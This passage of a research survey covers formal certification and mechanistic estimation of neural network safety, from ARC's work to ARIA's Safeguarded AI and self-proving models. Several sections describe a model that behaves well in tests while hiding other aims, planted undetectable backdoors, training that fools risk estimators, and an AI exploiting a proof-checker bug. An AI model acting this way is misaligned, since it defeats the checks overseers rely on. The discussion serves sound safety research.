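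Another version of the principle drops this check and relies on how the advice was made. An *explaining algorithm* follows training and builds the advice as the network learns, taking about as long as training does. The resulting estimates should be accurate on average over the random choices made in training. An accepted certificate, by contrast, establishes a claim about one particular network, however its weights were chosen.

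Christiano and colleagues expect that valid arguments will sometimes make an estimate worse. Suppose two parts of a network add 5 and −5 to a risk score, and the estimator initially assumes that each adds 0. Its total of 0 happens to be right. If a producer correctly points out the −5 but leaves out the 5, the estimate falls to −5 and the network looks safer than it is. Someone else could correct the estimate by pointing out the 5, but the regulator can't know whether any such argument is still missing. A valid proof doesn't have this problem, because no later argument can overturn it.

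### Rare words from small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random strings of tokens, such as English words or pieces of computer code, and estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They picked tokens that a model ranked first between once in 100,000 and once in a billion strings. To find the true frequencies, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings of each kind. Each estimator could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have returned zero.

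One group of methods, called *importance sampling*, looks for strings that make the target token more likely, samples them more often, and then gives them less weight to correct for the oversampling. If a string is 1,000 times as common in the new sample as in the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth of an appearance.

ARC's alternative splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, combining the first part from each run with the second part from every run. For example, suppose the model chooses the target token when the two parts add up to more than 5, and two runs give (3, 1) and (1, 3). Neither run produces the token, but recombining them also gives (1, 1) and (3, 3). Only (3, 3) adds up to more than 5, so the estimated probability is one in four. With 65,536 runs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect much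 rarer events.

Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which looks for bad inputs, was more accurate than the method based on internal activations. ARC continued with the activation-based method because a search is useless when nobody can find a bad input. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input solves a cryptographic puzzle.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the output, so its estimate falls to zero. It also reports that treating uncorrelated activations as independent tends to give estimates that are too high, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. The paper proposes estimating the probability of a rare event in stages. If one output in 1,000 passes a first threshold, one in 1,000 of those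 passes a second, and one in 1,000 of those passes a third, the probability of passing all three is one in a billion.

### Networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with networks whose weights are random. These have no learned structure, so the estimator needs no advice. The method, *cumulant propagation*, starts with the average and spread of the inputs, then calculates the averages, variances and correlations of the neurons in each layer.

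The two-neuron network from the first section, with h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a) and y = h₁ + 0.9h₂, shows why the correlations matter. Suppose a and b are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. A standard formula gives a mean of 0.564 for each neuron, so we can calculate the mean of y as 1.9 × 0.564 = 1.07 without running the network. If we assumed the neurons were independent, we would calculate the variance of y as 1.23. Including their correlation gives the true variance of 0.66, which is lower because one neuron is always inactive when the other is active.

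A deep network also has connections among groups of three, four or more neurons. Including larger groups usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed number of sufficiently wide layers, the method can reach a given accuracy n times as fast as sampling, up to a constant factor, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The theorem applies when the required accuracy is high enough and the activation functions are polynomials, but the experiments used ReLU.

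With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they included groups of four neurons. These figures count only arithmetic operations, and the current programs spend most of their running time on other work.

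Wu and colleagues also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, they got a typical error under 30% for events with a probability near one in 570,000. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation would usually produce no such event. ARC wants this kind of result for catastrophes, but so far it has been shown only for untrained networks.

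In 2026 ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited others to improve on these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

Training removes the randomness that the theorem relies on. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger one, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates became less reliable as the network learned. In 2025, ARC also reported progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final weights. The advice lists the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates such a network, but the estimator was unfinished.

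### From ten weights to 432

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, meant as test cases for attempts to understand a network completely. ARC has spent the most time on networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | far more efficient than sampling |
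| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

The smallest network has to pick the smaller of two numbers. ARC built an ideal version by hand, which computes max(0, x₁ − x₀) in one neuron and max(0, x₀ − x₁) in the other, just like the two-neuron network. The trained version is slightly inaccurate. Its output is linear in each of several wedge-shaped regions, and it can be checked from the weights that it answers correctly in all but two of them. In those two, it compares the numbers with multipliers that differ by about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal, which happens about once in 13,000 times. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate as accurately.

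ARC also measures how complete an explanation is by counting, in bits, the surprising facts it relies on. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative counts as one bit, and finding that two numbers agree to one part in 2,048 counts as 11. The explanation of the smallest network uses about 40 bits. ARC considers an explanation complete if its total is no larger than the number of bits training needed to select the weights, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard. As with case splitting in verifiers, checking every region would not scale to much deeper networks.

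ARC worked out what five of the 16 neurons do in the network with 432 parameters. One neuron, for example, approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest. The other 11 neurons are mostly more densely connected, and the small errors in each description add up. ARC used these findings to build a better network by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy, but they did not help it estimate the trained network's accuracy. ARC has made that estimate a public challenge and would regard success as a major breakthrough.

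### Whether anyone can find the explanations

The matching sampling principle implies that good advice exists, but not that anyone can find it. In the earlier cases in this report, the producer often had to do much more work than the checker, and explaining a large network might take more work than training it.

Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he became ARC's executive director, divides the programme into two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be right, is that every surprising regularity in a computation has an explanation. He rates the second, that finding these explanations is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, at "less than 50-50". His main evidence is that mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered. But a single pattern often took them decades, and a large network may contain an enormous number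 of patterns. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

So far, the results on trained networks favour the sceptics. ARC has solved problems about random networks with hundreds of thousands of weights, but had trouble with a trained network of 432 weights. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, also from 2026, acknowledges that the team doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires advice, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

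Language models raise a further difficulty because some of their behaviour depends on facts about the world. A model's weights can't explain why users ask for help with homework more often than with poetry. ARC would learn such facts by sampling real inputs, and use mechanistic reasoning only for the network. The argument is that training may have shaped the network to look good to its developers, whereas the world has not been optimised to fool anyone, unless someone has tampered with the data. ARC has done little concrete work on this part of the plan.

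### Advice from someone who wants to mislead

A dishonest producer could search for a network whose danger the estimator misses, then supply advice that omits it. Inspecting the finished weights might not help. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that reading its code reveals nothing useful beyond what running it would show. If someone scrambled a network this way, no practical analysis of its weights could uncover a hidden trigger.

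ARC therefore wants to watch the network being trained and record each new piece of structure as it appears. If the network learns a scientific fact that it could use to cause harm, the advice should then include that fact too. This may protect a developer from its own model, but it doesn't solve the regulator's problem, because a company could submit a false training record or train one model and deliver another. A regulator would have to supervise the training or demand a cryptographic proof that it took place as described. Such proofs take a lot of computation even when they only cover running a finished model.

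The deception could also come from the network itself. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked why a model that can learn to pass behavioural tests would not also learn to fool the explanations. Christiano replied that a model can behave well on every training input while planning to behave differently elsewhere, so behavioural tests can't distinguish it from an honest model. A good mechanistic estimate would reflect how the model reaches its answers, so training could penalise the plan itself. He added that ARC would evaluate any method against a model that was trying to defeat it.

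That reply assumes that the estimator stays accurate when a network is trained to lower its estimated risk. Such training can make the network safer, but it can also favour weights for which the estimate is too low. The theorem about random networks does not rule this out, because it limits only the average error over all possible weights, and training can select weights with larger errors. With a sound checker, the same training could at worst produce a network for which no certificate can be found.

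## Which properties of behaviour could be certified

A sound checker never accepts a false claim, but someone first has to find a claim worth checking. For a useful certificate to be possible, a property of a network's behaviour has to pass four tests:

1. Someone can write the property as an exact statement.
2. Someone can describe the inputs it covers, and these include the inputs that matter in use.
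3. Some proof of the statement is short enough to check.
4. The network in the proof is the one that runs, down to its arithmetic.

The table applies these tests to six properties.

| Property | Exact statement | Inputs | Proof short enough | Same network | Result from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | yes | small changes to chosen examples | often, for image classifiers | except for rounding | Kaulen and colleagues |
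| Limits and stability of a controller | yes, given equations of motion | a range of positions and speeds | often, for small networks | except for rounding | Li and colleagues |
| Exact computation on a finite domain | yes | all of them | yes, for networks written for it | yes, in 32-bit arithmetic | Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
| Average accuracy on a defined distribution | yes | only if someone can define the distribution | for tiny networks or a fixed list of tests | yes, with a commitment to the weights | zkLLMPoT, for a fixed list of texts |
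| A language model never producing certain outputs | for exact strings, not for meanings | all prompts up to some length | not with current verifiers | possible, with proofs of inference | none in the 2026 verifiers' competition |
| Honesty, or no hidden aims | no | every situation the model may meet | no statement to prove | no statement to prove | none |

### Properties with a formula

Local robustness is a good candidate for certification because one formula works for every classifier, and a box around a photograph is easy to describe. But the box contains only images with small changes to each pixel. Fog or a tilted camera can move the image outside the box, where the proof no longer applies.

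A controller needs a different kind of claim, because each of its decisions affects the next input. Suppose x is a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, positive on the right and negative on the left. In each step, a small network moves the car by

u = −0.5 max(0, x) + 0.4 max(0, −x).

The new distance, x + u, is 0.5x if the car was on the right and 0.6x if it was on the left. The function V(x) = x² is 0 at the centre and positive everywhere else, and each step reduces it to 25% or 36% of its previous value, so the car approaches the centre from any starting point. A function like V is called a *Lyapunov function*. It makes the proof short because the checker only has to examine one step to prove something about all future steps.

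For realistic controllers, V is often a second neural network. Li and colleagues combine the controller, V and the equations of motion into one large function, then use α,β-CROWN to prove that V falls throughout a region. V is 0 at the target and can't fall further, so they allow a small tolerance. A similar method uses *barrier functions* to prove that a machine never enters an unsafe region. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team reported a technique in 2025 that can more than halve the running time of Lyapunov proofs.

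Exact computation on a finite domain passes all four tests when a producer designs the network for it, as with the network that checks 16-digit card numbers. Someone must already know the rule to design such a network.

Average accuracy is easy to write as a formula, but the formula needs a distribution of inputs. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues could weight every sequence equally. Nobody can define the distribution of photographs that a car's camera will take next year. A producer can replace the distribution with a fixed list of test cases, as zkLLMPoT does with texts, but the proof then covers only that list.

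### Forbidden strings and hidden aims

The claim "This language model never outputs the following 40-character password" is exact but usually false. Language models sample each token using probabilities from softmax, which are never 0 in exact arithmetic, so every string has some chance of appearing. A developer could make the claim true by discarding unlikely tokens, or could claim only that the password's probability is below some limit.

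Even then, the proof would have to cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of 1,000-token prompts has 4,699 digits. Transformers of two or three layers are already difficult to verify with current tools, so ruling out a bad prompt for a large model is not practical.

A filter that withholds any answer containing the password makes the claim easy to prove without looking at the weights. That may be all a company needs to protect a password, but a filter like this doesn't help with dangerous instructions, which a model can rephrase, translate or spread over several answers. A filter for meanings would need a definition of the forbidden meaning, and in practice that definition would be another neural network.

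*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. A ban on lying requires the same method, so honesty cannot be certified without one.

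Researchers could train a small program to read from a model's activations whether the model treats a sentence as true. The claim that the model's answer always agrees with this reading would be exact, and a verifier might be able to prove it for a small enough model. But the proof would establish honesty only if the reading captured what the model believes, and nobody knows how to specify that condition.

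The absence of hidden aims is even harder to certify, because it concerns situations that may not have arisen yet. Testing cannot establish it either. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a system might detect features that occur only in tests and behave well whenever it finds them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose *guaranteed safe AI*, a way to make guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. It has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

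In Komendantskaya's small braking example, the world model is the equations for the two cars, the specification is that the gap between them stays above zero, and the verifier has to prove that the network brakes hard enough to meet this specification.

The certificate may be a proof that harm never occurs in the world model or an upper limit on the probability that it does. The definition also admits estimates that become reliable only as computing time grows, so it is broader than the meaning of "certificate" used here. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would give. For specifications, the options range from having none, through handwritten rules for a few narrow properties, to a complete account of everything people might want. The best verifiers would produce proofs short enough for people to read, though a proof that only a machine can check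 is enough to establish the claim.

They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by saying that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. This lower bound can fall quickly. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. If ε is one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of safety over that time is only about 37%. To keep it at 99.9%, ε would have to be about one in a million.

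People's behaviour is especially hard to predict, so the world model can list what they might do without giving probabilities, and the verifier must then cover every possibility. For example, the model could allow a pedestrian to run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. Someone standing a metre from the road could then be in it within a third of a second. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop, so nobody could prove that braking would prevent it from hitting a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. This model is cautious enough to trust, but almost no ordinary driving can be proved safe under it.

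People outside this group also support the general idea. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas. One advocate goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI* and proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans selling medicines without them.

### The case against, premise by premise

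Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats will not arrive soon. Some of the argument's five premises have held up better than others.

**Proofs apply to symbolic descriptions of the world, not to the world itself.** Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool checked for bugs in the code, but not for problems in the descent through the atmosphere or a failed transistor. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee depends on the world model, but answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is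 a good reason to write the assumptions down, but in giving it they concede Dickson's point that no proof removes them.

**The worst threats are too complex to model.** Dickson considers a proposal to prove that a DNA synthesis machine can't make anything harmful, which would require simulating the human body. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter on the essay objected that the proposal was only to rule out certain pathogens, which is the example Dalrymple and colleagues give. That narrower claim can be certified using a list of sequences, but it doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list.

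Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. They may be right, but such a world model might exist only in the system's weights, where no regulator could inspect it.

**Nobody can measure the starting conditions.** Even a perfect model of the body would need data about a particular body. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A proof can avoid exact measurements by covering a range of starting conditions, as verifiers do for aircraft positions, but the range must be small enough for the proof to succeed. Nobody knows how to describe a suitable range for a virus in a human body.

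**AI will help too late.** Dickson expected AI to get better at proving theorems but not at building models of physics or biology, and thought that major help with serious threats would require superintelligence. Dickson was right about theorem proving but seems too pessimistic about cyberattacks, where the system to be modelled is software. The cases considered here include nothing in biology comparable to Claude's proofs about code libraries.

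**A proof may not describe the system in use.** Dickson writes that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot know whether a proof matches the system that answers. This was fair in 2024, but cryptographic proofs of inference can now tie an answer to weights the provider has committed to. These proofs do not help with a physical machine, whose owner could have changed a part. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that provably detects tampering and erases its secret keys, but someone would still have to confirm that the hardware was built as designed.

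In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis also argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools, and that proofs that treat its arithmetic as exact are irrelevant to the model that runs. Models of that size are still too large, but the objection about arithmetic no longer applies to every network, since some certificates cover 32-bit arithmetic and some models use only whole numbers.

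The same speaker argues that a world model replaces one problem with another, because someone must now show that the model matches reality, and that the time would be better spent listing what could go wrong. Unlike such a list, though, a Lyapunov proof shows that a controller avoids the dangers in every position. The objection is much stronger for a chatbot, because the world model would have to include the people who read its answers.

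Another suggestion is to use AI only to write verified software, then run that software instead of the AI. The speaker welcomes such software but doubts that it can replace general AI. Learned systems will remain better at some tasks, and anyone can turn a question-answering tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing what it says.

### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that countries would then agree to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's outputs against a world model and a specification.

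In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to choose a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

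The programme's goal changed too. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple, who is now an adviser. The programme has dropped its plan for a second round of projects on physical systems and is concentrating on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

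This moves the work towards properties that pass the four tests. Code has an exact meaning, and a specification such as "this program never reads memory outside its own area" resembles the policy for packet filters. The research programme may well produce useful certificates this way, but they will mostly concern the code that AI systems write rather than the systems' own behaviour.

Ammann also wants tools for *neural certificates*, such as learned Lyapunov functions. AI would do the hard work of finding the certificates, and a small checker would verify them. The checker is not yet small, because a learned Lyapunov function is itself a network, and checking that it always decreases currently takes a large verifier such as α,β-CROWN. To keep the checker small, the verifier would have to produce its own certificate for the checker to verify.

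### When AI writes the proofs

Necula and Lee's theorem prover needed a programmer's help with simple arithmetic. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic model completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, ahead of a human project with the same aim. Lean checks such a proof down to what Hales (2026) calls "the fundamental rules of logic" in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

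A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

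Of the three kinds of work a certificate requires, these results change only finding a proof, which is now much easier. For compact proofs, people did most of this work by hand. An AI system could now try many explanations, write a program for each and prove the programs sound in Lean. None of this requires trust in the AI, because a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

A better proof producer, such as a more capable AI, can find a shorter proof than any previously known. With card numbers, for example, tracking running totals replaced testing every number. But if a claim has no short proof, no producer can supply one. This may be the case for the noise in trained networks.

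The difficulty of *stating the property* has hardly changed. Xena reports that, of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. A mathematician can find this mismatch by comparing the code with the paper, but a formal version of "this model is honest" has no agreed statement to be compared with.

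AI can help by drafting specifications and looking for cases where two drafts conflict. People then have to decide which draft matches what they meant. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, what people have to trust will mainly be the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme aims to help people inspect them.

When proofs are easy to produce, bugs in the checker also become a greater risk. Lean has had a soundness bug, and an AI system trained to get its proofs accepted might find another and exploit it. A regulator can reduce this risk with a second, independently written checker, as Appel and colleagues suggested.

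A regulator can also require the producer to supply the proof. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection can find certain planted flaws, so without a certificate, an inspection that finds no flaws doesn't prove that the network is safe.

### Certifying one answer at a time

It may be possible to prove that one of a model's answers is right even when nobody can prove that the model is always right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then prove to a fixed verification program that it is correct.

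A model asked for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 would return 18 together with the multipliers 4 and −5. Since 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, no common divisor can be larger than 18. If the model returned 9 instead, no multipliers could prove that answer correct. The model may have learned a strange method or guessed, but the user needs to trust only the few lines of code that check the multipliers.

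In general the proof can be a conversation, in which the program asks random questions and the model replies. Two conditions define success:

- For most inputs, the model gives a correct answer and the program accepts it.
- For every input, no model can get a wrong answer accepted with a probability above some small limit δ.

Training can improve the first condition, which is an average. The second is a theorem about the program, so it doesn't depend on training. The user can make δ as small as they like by repeating the questions. If a wrong answer passes each round with probability at most 1/2, whatever happened in earlier rounds, it passes 20 rounds with probability below one in a million.

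Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. In *transcript learning*, it imitates recorded conversations that the program accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, it produces its own conversations and receives a reward when the program accepts them. Training a model to justify its answers could also change the answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by having one model solve the problem and training a second to prove whatever answer the first gives.

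Single answers do much better on the four tests. The certificate has to cover only the input the user has just supplied, and the proof can be short even if the model has a trillion weights. Because the certificate concerns the answer and not the weights, it still holds if the company has secretly replaced the model. The main drawback is that the user gets no certified answer when the model fails to prove one. A mathematician can then wait or try again, but a car needs a simpler backup controller that is always available.

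The answer still needs an exact specification. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on verification programs that people design by hand. People can write such a program to check a divisor, a delivery route or a piece of code, but not medical advice or a summary of a novel. Some researchers train the verifier as well, which extends the method to vaguer tasks, but then no theorem guarantees that the verifier rejects every wrong answer.

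A proved answer can also do harm that its specification doesn't mention. Suppose a model writes a program to sort a company's customer records and proves that the output is always in the right order. The program could also send a copy of the records to someone else, and the proof would still hold. To prevent this, the specification would also have to forbid sending the data anywhere else.
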